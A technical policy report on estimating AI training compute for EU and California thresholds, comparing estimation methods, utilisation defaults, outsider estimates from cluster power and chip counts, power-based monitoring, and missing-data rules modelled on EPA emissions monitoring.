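For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the European Commission leaves out a model's training compute if the model is used as a teacher, but counts it if the developer reuses the model's parameters as a starting point. These rules conflict when a developer prunes a large model and then uses the original as the teacher. For example, training an original with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twelve times as much as training the one-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens.

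Averaging the two estimates wouldn't show whether the chips were inefficient or were doing other work. The geometric mean of 6.0 × 10^22 and 6.6 × 10^23 is 2.0 × 10^23, and the harmonic mean is 1.1 × 10^23. Both would place Model H above the threshold.

The Commission's choice of threshold doesn't depend much on Model H's true total. The median of the Commission's eight estimates is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If Model H's true total were 6.0 × 10^22, the median would fall only to about 1.4 × 10^23.

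### What caused each gap

In most of these cases, the developer's recorded chip-hours are less of a problem than the value an estimator multiplies them by. The main exception is Model H, whose chip-hours may include work other than training the final model.

| Comparison | Size of the gap | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, two methods for 23 models | 1.4 times on average | A mixture of assumed utilisation and different ways of counting operations; circular estimates make the gap look smaller |
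| The 2017 transformer, short formula against detailed count | 1.36 times | Parameters that the chip looks up instead of multiplying |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short formula against detailed count | 6% | Attention, which the short formula leaves out |
| Cluster the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 8-bit against 16-bit peak | 2 times | Number format |
| EngGPT2, 8% utilisation applied to pre-training | 2.6 times too low | Utilisation from a different stage |
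| EngGPT2, 50% default | 2.5 times too high | Actual utilisation far below the default |
| EngGPT2, short formula with all 16 billion parameters | 4.2 times too high | Inactive parameters counted |
| Thomson, stage values against a uniform 30% | 2.2 times | Probably the share of time the chips were busy, used as a share of peak speed |
| Model H, hardware-based estimate against 10 trillion tokens | 11 times | Not established; possibly a teacher model, pruning in steps, low utilisation or a higher token count |

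## Estimates made by outsiders: analysts, regulators and cloud providers

The developers of Thomson and EngGPT2 knew how many chip-hours they had used, but outsiders usually have to infer the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation from public evidence. The errors in these estimates multiply.

### Where the inputs come from

Companies often announce chip counts, but usually for a cluster rather than a training run. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta used only 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025. An outsider who assumed 100,000 chips, 90 days and 40% utilisation would have estimated 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate from the model's parameters and data was about a sixth of that, 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it was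 preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

Purchase records overstate the number of working chips, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. The overstatement is large for a company that is buying quickly. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was running.

Outsiders estimate a training run's duration from dates. A run can't start before its cluster works or end after the model's release. Within that window, they assume a typical length, such as three months. If large runs take two to four months, this guess can be up to 50% too high or 25% too low.

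If the developer hasn't named the chip, Epoch AI may infer it from the company and the year, for instance by assuming that Google used the TPU generation current at the time. Outsiders also have to guess the number format, and they usually base their utilisation estimates on comparable models.

Suppose the number of chips could be off by a factor of 2, the duration by 1.4, the utilisation by 1.5 and the peak speed by 2. The combined uncertainty is about a factor of three if the errors are independent, but more than eight if they all raise or all lower the estimate.

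### From site power to chips

When a company hasn't announced a chip count, an outsider can estimate one from the site's electricity supply:

number of chips = site power / (power per chip × server overhead × cooling overhead)

The server overhead covers equipment such as CPUs, network switches and storage. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.82, because an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs draw 5.6. The cooling overhead, known as power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Specialised AI data centres in the United States averaged a PUE of 1.14 in 2023.

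An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1,450 watts of site power. A 150-megawatt site could therefore run about 103,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Epoch AI itself assumes different power overheads in different projects. Its database of models uses a PUE of 1.08 for 2025, which would imply 109,000 H100s at the same site. Its estimate of the resources behind xAI's Grok 4 uses a server overhead of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.2, which would imply 88,000.

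The type of chip matters more. The table shows the hardware a site could run with 100 megawatts for computing equipment, excluding cooling. It uses Epoch AI's server power figure for each chip and its 14% allowance for other computing equipment. An H100 equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100. Epoch AI compares chips in 8-bit format, and the last column assumes the same ratios hold in 16-bit format.

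| Chip | Power per chip, with servers and network | Number of chips | H100 equivalents | 90-day run at 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 watts | 108,000 | 34,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 watts | 69,000 | 69,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 watts | 115,000 | 75,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 watts | 48,000 | 121,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

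Mistaking GB200s for H100s would make the estimate 43% too low.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has disclosed both the chips and the power at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, which allows a rough check on the method. By April 2026, the sites held about 200,000 H100s or similar chips, 140,000 GB200s or similar, and 110,000 of the newer GB300s. Using Epoch AI's figures, these chips would need about 830 megawatts before cooling, while SpaceX reported about 1.0 gigawatt. A PUE of 1.2 would explain the difference, but if SpaceX's figure already excludes cooling, the method would have overestimated the number of chips by about a fifth.

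### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI's Grok 3 shows how an outsider gets from a cluster to a number of operations. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. The result was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

According to public information, xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Those chips would need 44 days to do this at 40% utilisation or 59 days at 30%, so the estimate is plausible.

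Musk then said that pre-training Grok 3 had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2, which would be 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. He gave few other details. In *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used the first Colossus site, which then had about 100,000 H100s.

R&D World reported that training Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours. On 100,000 chips, that would take 83 days, which fits between the opening of Colossus in September 2024 and the model's release in February 2025. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, the total would be 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which roughly matches the tenfold increase Musk claimed.

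Epoch AI's estimate is 1.6 times as high. Over 200 million GPU-hours, it implies that the GPUs averaged 65% of their 16-bit peak, which is hard to believe for such a large run, or 32% of their 8-bit peak, which is reasonable. xAI may have trained partly in 8-bit format, the reported hours may leave out some of the training, or the estimate may be too high. R&D World also reported a comment by Musk that Colossus might be closer to 15 times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer. Fifteen times Grok 2's compute would be 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure, but a more powerful cluster isn't necessarily used for proportionally more training.

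Epoch AI labels the Grok 3 estimate "high-precision". If that label corresponds to the best grade in its database, the true value has a 90% chance of lying between 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The top of that range is too high if the reported hours are right, because the chips would have had to run at almost full speed in 8-bit format throughout. The whole range is above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

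Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 builds on the one for Grok 3, so any errors in that one carry over. Epoch AI assumed an increase over Grok 3's training and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. It warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague. It puts the training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The estimate also depends on the kind of training xAI added. If Grok 4 used 46 million more chip-hours than Grok 3, all for reinforcement learning at 15% utilisation, they would add about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would add 6.6 × 10^25.

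Epoch AI also converted Grok 4's chip-hours into electricity. It multiplied them by 700 watts and the two overheads, then by three-quarters because chips in training draw less than their maximum power on average, and got 310 gigawatt-hours. A regulator with a meter reading for the run could reverse this calculation to check the chip-hours. Leaving out the three-quarters would make the chip-hours 25% too low. Epoch AI's own electricity figure can't be used for this check because it was calculated from the chip-hours.

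### Models with no known cluster

For many models, outsiders don't know which cluster the developer used. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. It labelled nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, it gave no number and inferred from the model's performance and the developer's resources that the model had passed the threshold.

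GPT-4 is on the list at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, labelled low-precision. The reported 25,000 A100s would need 78 days at 40% utilisation to perform that many operations, so the figure is plausible, but it depends on second-hand reports. If "low-precision" means a factor of ten in either direction, the true value could be as low as 2.1 × 10^24. GPT-4 is therefore more likely than not above the EU's threshold, but the published range of uncertainty includes values below it.

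Outsiders can also estimate a range for training compute from a developer's remarks about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their scores on standard tests. For each test, it fitted a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then read off the compute that matched the new model's scores and took the median across tests. To check the method, it left out known models one at a time and predicted their compute. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

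Errors of that size can make a model appear to exceed the EU's threshold when it doesn't. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI didn't use test scores for reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation when they answer and may score higher than their training compute would suggest.

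Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't confidently rule out that they exceeded that amount. A regulator could use such a list to decide which developers to question, but not to decide whether a particular model is covered.

### Dividing a developer's fleet

Estimates of a company's total computing capacity can be better than estimates for its individual models. In September 2026, Epoch AI published figures for five leading developers. OpenAI's is among the best supported, because the company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips in four steps:

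1. It adjusted for rounding and for a 10% chance that the figure included cooling.
2. It divided the power among types of Nvidia chip in line with Nvidia's sales, allowing for the delay before installation.
3. It divided each type's share by the power that one chip and its supporting equipment need.
4. It converted the chips into H100 equivalents and added them up.

The estimate from power was 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing was 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

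Epoch AI also had to estimate how much of Google's hardware Google DeepMind used. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which an estimated 69% were running. About half of the running capacity served Google's cloud business. Epoch AI attributed 35% of that half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind. This comes to 46% of the running capacity, or 1.58 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. For 2024, when Google hadn't disclosed the split, Epoch AI called its estimate of DeepMind's share a "fairly unprincipled guess".

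Most of this capacity doesn't go into any single model. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research and development, and the rest to serving users. The research and development share would equal roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

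At 40% utilisation, the 384,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2024 could have performed 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5% of that amount. This figure is low-precision, but even if the true value were three times as high, an estimate based on the whole fleet would have been far too high. Similarly, Meta used 32,000 chips for Behemoth, less than 5% of the more than 700,000 H100 equivalents it owned at the end of 2024.

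Epoch AI doesn't model utilisation in these estimates, so a chip that a developer has rented but left idle counts as much as one being used for training.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company has better evidence than an analyst about the chips it rents out. It knows which customer reserved them, what type they are, how the servers are connected and how many hours the customer held them. It doesn't normally see the customer's code, so it can't tell how many operations the chips performed or whether they were training a model.

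Multiplying these chip-hours by the peak speed therefore gives only an upper limit on training compute. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips can perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, or 1.03 × 10^26 in 8-bit format. If the cloud company doesn't know which format the customer used, it can't rule out that the customer passed California's threshold. If the customer spent half the time answering users' queries, the training compute could be many times lower than either figure.

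Network records provide limited evidence of whether a customer is training a large model. Training on thousands of chips normally requires fast connections between them, so a customer that rents scattered servers is less likely to be training one. But a customer with a fast network may instead be running a model too large for one server.

The ceiling can still rule out small customers. For example, a customer whose only chips are 500 H100s rented for 60 days could not reach 10^25 FLOP in any number format. However, large developers rent from several companies. OpenAI mainly used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, while Anthropic used Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. If a developer rented enough chips from each of two companies for up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it could reach 10^25 by combining them, but neither company would see that much use on its own chips. Cloud companies also rent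 chips from one another, so the hardware's owner may not know who the final user is.

### Estimating operations from power readings

A cloud company or an inspector could learn more by monitoring the chips while they work. A researcher tested this in a small experiment on two V100 GPUs, using readings of the chips' power, memory activity and data traffic. The estimator had no access to the training code.

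The researcher ran 88 training workloads with models of different shapes and sizes, and used a profiler to count the operations in each. The researcher used two-thirds of the workloads to calibrate the estimator and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory activity and data traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power only | 12.9% |
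| Small neural network with all three readings | 10.4% |

Power was the most useful reading, and the other two made the linear formula slightly worse. If this also holds on larger systems, an inspector might need only electricity meters. The errors are medians, so half the workloads had larger errors.

The researcher then tried to distort the estimates. Unusually large batches and unusual attention settings raised the median error to about 25% in the most effective attack, and the worst case understated the number of operations by 41%. With that error, a run of 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 5.9 × 10^24. Three six-second pauses made the monitoring software record one training run as four separate jobs. Limiting the chips' power had little effect. The neural network was the most accurate on unmanipulated workloads, but its estimates were the easiest to distort.

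These errors are much smaller than those in estimates from public information, but the conditions were favourable. All the workloads used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips active at least 80% of the time, and the researcher calibrated the estimator on the same two chips. A real run on thousands of newer chips would include failures, mixed number formats and long waits for data. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so a developer with more time and a stronger motive might find more effective attacks.

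### How the errors affect forecasts

Researchers also use outsiders' estimates to forecast the growth of AI training. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI computing clusters and found that the peak speed of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019. They assumed 40% utilisation to compare clusters with training runs.

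The assumed utilisation affects the estimated size of the runs more than their estimated growth. Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, had a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. In 90 days it could have performed 6.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, or 3.1 × 10^26 at 20%. If utilisation was the same for every cluster, assuming the wrong value would not change the estimated growth rate. If it fell from 40% to 20% over six years, the computing delivered would have grown 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

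Growth since then has been somewhat faster than Pilz and colleagues found. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2026, SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, roughly 1.1 million of them at the newer one. Doubling every nine months from 200,000 in March 2025 would have given 800,000 by then. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in June 2030. Doubling every seven months would take it to about 10^23 by that date.

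Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed legal compute thresholds. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median for 10^26 FLOP was 81. They started from the growth in total AI compute and assumed that 40% of that compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023.

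Errors that would be serious for one model matter less in this forecast. The two medians imply that 84 models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the method roughly assumes, about 25 of them are below 2 × 10^25. Overestimating every model's compute by a factor of two would therefore raise the forecast from about 140 models to 165.

The 40% share now looks high, at least for OpenAI. About half of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If most of that half went to experiments, as in 2024, final training runs took less than a quarter of the total. Using 25% for the whole industry would reduce the training compute of the forecast's models by a factor of 1.6 in 2025 and 2026 but only 1.2 in 2027 and 2028, so it would lower the median forecast by at most about 17 models. This is well within the range Kumar and Manning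 gave.

It is too early to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028, but the evidence so far is broadly consistent with it. They counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and Epoch AI's list had 33 a few months later. Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give just over 100 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148.

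Fewer disclosures may make such forecasts harder to check. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, although it estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. There was probably enough hardware for a larger run than Grok 4. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could already do more than 20 such runs a month in December 2025. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, this comes to more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month. A larger run may well have taken place without enough public information for anyone to estimate its compute.

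## Which value to assume when records are missing

Forecasters can tolerate wide error ranges, but a regulator may have to decide whether a particular model is above a threshold. If nobody recorded utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, someone has to assume a value. Epoch AI recommended 30% for language models in 2022, the European Commission assumed 50% in its examples, and the Frontier Model Forum multiplies chip-days by peak speed, which amounts to assuming 100%.

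### Four ways to fill the gap

The table applies these values, and a 40% default, to the earlier run of 20,000 H100s over 90 days in 16-bit format.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimate (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 100% (full peak speed) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

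For this run, the choice makes no difference in the EU, and in California only full speed changes the answer.

A central estimate with a range, such as 40% with limits of 30% and 50%, is the best choice for research and statistics. It is about as likely to be too high as too low, and readers can see how uncertain it is. A range is less useful in law when the resulting compute estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. For H100s training in 16-bit format, assuming 30–50% produces a compute range that includes 10^26 FLOP for any run between 56 and 94 million chip-hours. The regulator then has to decide whether to use the bottom, middle or top of the range.

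A fixed default makes the law predictable, because two developers with the same chips and hours get the same estimate and neither can argue for a convenient figure. With a 40% default, California's threshold is equivalent to 70 million H100-hours, which a developer can plan around. But actual utilisation varies too much for one value to suit every run. A 40% default is within the Commission's 30% margin of error only if the chips averaged between 28% and 52%. The 6,144 B300s that trained Beam averaged about 14% over calendar time. The default would put Beam's pre-training at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold and almost three times the useful computation the chips did.

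Assuming full speed can't understate the total compute if the other inputs are right, so it works well for clearing models. But it is a poor way to classify the models it doesn't clear, because it overstates the compute of a run at 40% utilisation by a factor of 2.5 and would overstate Beam's by a factor of seven.

The two standard methods have different weaknesses, so combining them can help. Suppose the developer of the 20,000-chip run has no utilisation log but knows that the model has 400 billion parameters, all active, and processed 20 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 31%. A hardware-based estimate that assumes the default utilisation of 40% gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

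Averaging the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates would probably give a worse result than using the architecture-based estimate alone. If the architecture-based estimate is accurate to about 10% and the hardware-based one to about 40%, and their errors are independent, a simple average has an error of about 21%, roughly twice that of the architecture-based estimate. Weighting them by inverse variance would be better, and would give the architecture-based estimate 94% of the weight. The hardware-based estimate is more useful as a check on the token count.

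### Who bears the error

If the default is too low, estimates for large runs fall below the threshold, and the public bears the risk from models that the law was meant to cover but nobody examines. If it is too high, developers of smaller models have to meet duties that lawmakers didn't intend for them. The table shows how much computing a developer has actually done when its estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP.

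| Actual utilisation | With a 30% default | With a 40% default | At full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 |

Under any fixed default, a developer whose chips average 60% utilization can do three times as much training as one whose chips average 20% before its estimate reaches the threshold. The default therefore favours developers whose utilization is above it. Those are probably the largest developers, which have the most to gain from tuning their software.

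A regulator could choose the default by comparing the cost of the two mistakes. Suppose that missing a model above the threshold is *k* times as bad as wrongly covering one below it. The regulator should then cover a model whenever the chance that it is above the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This is the same as assuming a utilisation that is higher than a share *k*/(1 + *k*) of the plausible values. If the plausible values are spread evenly between 30% and 50%:

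- With *k* = 1, the regulator should assume 40%.
- With *k* = 4, it should assume 46%.
- With *k* = 19, it should assume 49%.

Even a very cautious regulator wouldn't assume 100% utilization on these grounds. The argument for assuming 100% depends on how developers would respond to that assumption.

### The incentive to keep records

A developer that can replace the default with its own records will do so only when they show a lower value. Suppose utilisation among developers is spread evenly between 20% and 60%, and the default is 40%. Developers below 40% produce their logs, while those above it say they have none. The developers without logs average 50%, so the regulator raises the default to match. Those between 40% and 50% now produce their logs too, and the rest average 55%. The default eventually reaches 60%, with almost every developer producing records. Economists call this unravelling,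 and it is the best argument for a default at or above the top of the plausible range.

The incentive affects only developers near a threshold. Even at full speed, reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit format, so a developer that used fewer hours does not need a utilisation log. A developer that used 30 million hours would exceed the threshold at any utilisation above about 9%, so a log is unlikely to help it.

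A high default also can't improve the records for models that developers have already trained, because nobody can create a log afterwards, so a central estimate is fairer for those models. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, which they compare to the "fair value" estimates that accountants make for assets without a market price. They suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods and margins of error. They also see a separate cost threshold as a backstop, because an auditor can check what a developer paid an outside supplier even if nobody knows how many operations the payment covered.

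The EU already has one default for missing records, which covers firms that modify another company's model. Their limit is normally one-third of the original model's training compute. If a firm can't be expected to know that compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes its own thresholds. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. Here the cautious assumption is a low one, because a lower figure for the original makes the modification larger by comparison.

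The substitute can be much stricter than the normal limit. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal limit would be 2.7 × 10^24, but the substitute is 3.3 × 10^22, about 80 times lower. Thomson, the legal model built on Qwen3.5, would exceed the substitute even on the lowest estimate given earlier, 1.2 × 10^23. But it would be well below the normal limit if Qwen3.5 took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

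This default puts pressure on the wrong company. The company that modifies the model has a strong reason to find the original compute figure, but the original provider holds the records and loses nothing directly by keeping them private. The Commission reduces the burden on the modifying company by limiting its documentation duties to the modification.

### Using the peak of the smallest number format

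In a Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues propose three ways to handle weak or conflicting records. One is the rule for mixed number formats described earlier, which applies the smallest format's peak speed to all the work.

This approach is simple because a developer needs to know only which formats it used, not how long it used each one. If the assumed utilisation is right, the mix of formats can't make the estimate too low.

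The overstatement is largest when the developer hardly used the smaller format. On an H100, where 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the estimate is too high by a factor of 2 − *s*, where *s* is the share of operations in 8-bit format. The factor is 1.5 if half the operations were in 8-bit and 1.9 if a tenth were. The estimate is within the Commission's 30% margin only if at least 57% of the operations were in 8-bit.

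The study's example is an extreme case, in which a chip trains one model in 16-bit format while running a finished model in 8-bit. None of the training uses 8-bit, so the rule doubles the training estimate. The rule would also count the computation used to run the finished model, unless the developer could separate it from the training.

The rule gives the correct total if the estimator also measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak. For the 20,000-chip run with half its operations in each format, that utilisation is 27%. The rule overstates the total only when the estimator assumes a utilisation figure or uses one measured against a different peak.

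### Taking the harmonic mean of the two methods

The study's annex recommends combining the hardware-based estimate *A* and the architecture-based estimate *B* with the harmonic mean:

*C* = 2*AB* / (*A* + *B*)

Erben and colleagues say this makes the measurement more robust, which is true for large overestimates because the harmonic mean is never more than twice the lower figure. For example, 6.6 × 10^22 and 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP are close to the possible figures for the Commission's Model H. Their harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23, compared with 2.1 × 10^23 for the geometric mean and 3.6 × 10^23 for the ordinary average. If the higher estimate were ten times higher, the harmonic mean would rise only to 1.3 × 10^23.

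The same property makes the harmonic mean vulnerable to underestimates. If a model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and one estimate is correct, the provider can bring the combined figure below the EU's threshold by cutting the other estimate to slightly under half the true value. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a gap of that size would hardly look suspicious.

Favouring the lower estimate also conflicts with the study's rule on number formats, which deliberately favours the higher one. For the half-and-half run, the smallest-format rule gives 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP and a correct architecture-based estimate would give 8.2 × 10^25. Their harmonic mean, 9.8 × 10^25, is just below California's threshold, while their geometric mean, 1.005 × 10^26, is just above it. A regulator shouldn't decide such a case by choosing between two averages when one input is a known overestimate.

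### Treating a tenfold gap as a sign of non-compliance

Erben and colleagues would count a more than tenfold difference between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. The check takes little effort because the AI Act already lets the regulator request the information. It would also lead to few false accusations, since ordinary differences are much smaller.

But an honest provider could fail it. For example, Model H's possible elevenfold gap could come from running a teacher model on the same chips, which would not break the rules.

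A dishonest provider could easily pass this check. Suppose a model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and the provider reports only a third of the tokens. The architecture-based estimate falls to 5 × 10^24. If the provider also claims a utilisation of 13%, which is close to Beam's average over calendar time, the hardware-based estimate falls to the same figure. The researchers acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraud, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

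The tenfold limit is especially weak when combined with the harmonic mean. A provider could report 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP by one method and 5.5 × 10^24 by the other. These figures differ by slightly less than a factor of ten and their harmonic mean is slightly under 10^25, so a model trained with more than five times the threshold would fall under both limits. With the geometric mean, a model could use at most about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and still fall under both.

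A lower limit would work better if exceeding it led to questions instead of an accusation. The regulator could require the provider to explain its chip-hours, number formats and token count when the gap is more than two, and penalize only gaps the provider can't explain. The study also suggests calculating chip-hours from the energy used in training, which would be a more independent check if the electricity supplier provided the reading.

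### How US power plants replace missing readings

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addressed a similar problem in its rules for emissions monitors at power plants, 40 CFR Part 75, introduced in 1993. According to EPA's *Revisions to the Definitions and the Continuous Emission Monitoring Provisions* (2002), the value substituted for missing data depends mainly on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is roughly the share of operating hours with valid readings.

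The table gives the steps for sulphur dioxide from the current US federal regulation, *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR). Percentiles and maximums come from the previous 720 hours of valid readings.

| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Value substituted for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
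| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile, or that average if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile, or that average if higher |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest recorded value |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

For oxygen readings, the table uses low values instead of high ones, much as the Commission's cautious assumption for an unknown original model is low. The rules also have a counterpart to the smallest-format proposal, which applies to plants that burn two fuels at once. Such a plant may fill gaps with data from the fuel with the higher emissions, but it can avoid this by keeping separate records for the hours when it burns both.

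Similar steps for utilisation logs would raise the estimate less for short gaps than always assuming full speed. Suppose the log of the 20,000-chip run averages 40%, with 4% of the hours missing. Filling those hours with 45%, a possible 90th percentile, raises the average only to 40.2%. If 30% of the hours are missing and the developer has to fill them at full speed, the average rises to 58% and the estimate to 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate would pass 10^26 FLOP once about 42% of the hours were missing. A developer would have a reason to keep its logging software working, but one short failure wouldn't change the result much.

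The comparison fails when there are no earlier readings. A power plant runs for decades, so its past readings at a similar output are a good guide to a missing hour. For nitrogen oxides, the standard steps normally start only after 2,160 hours of valid readings, which is the length of a 90-day training run. For sulphur dioxide, a plant with no earlier valid readings must substitute the maximum potential value, according to the rule's text in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Initial missing data procedures*. The equivalent for a training run without any log is full peak speed, so the graduated steps would not help when a developer needs them most. Logs from a developer's earlier runs might fill the gap, but only if the chips, software and training stage were similar.

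Part 75 requires substitute values only for hours when the plant was operating, which an operator can usually tell from the electricity produced. When a training log has a gap, the training may have stopped too. Beam's run restarted 103 times, and assuming full speed for every missing hour could count a lot of computing that never happened. A developer would need a separate record, such as the chips' power use, to show which missing hours need a substitute value.

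Developers also have less financial reason to avoid overstatement than plants in an emissions trading programme. Those plants need allowances for the emissions they report, so every overstated tonne costs them money. Overstating training compute costs a developer nothing unless it pushes the model over a threshold.
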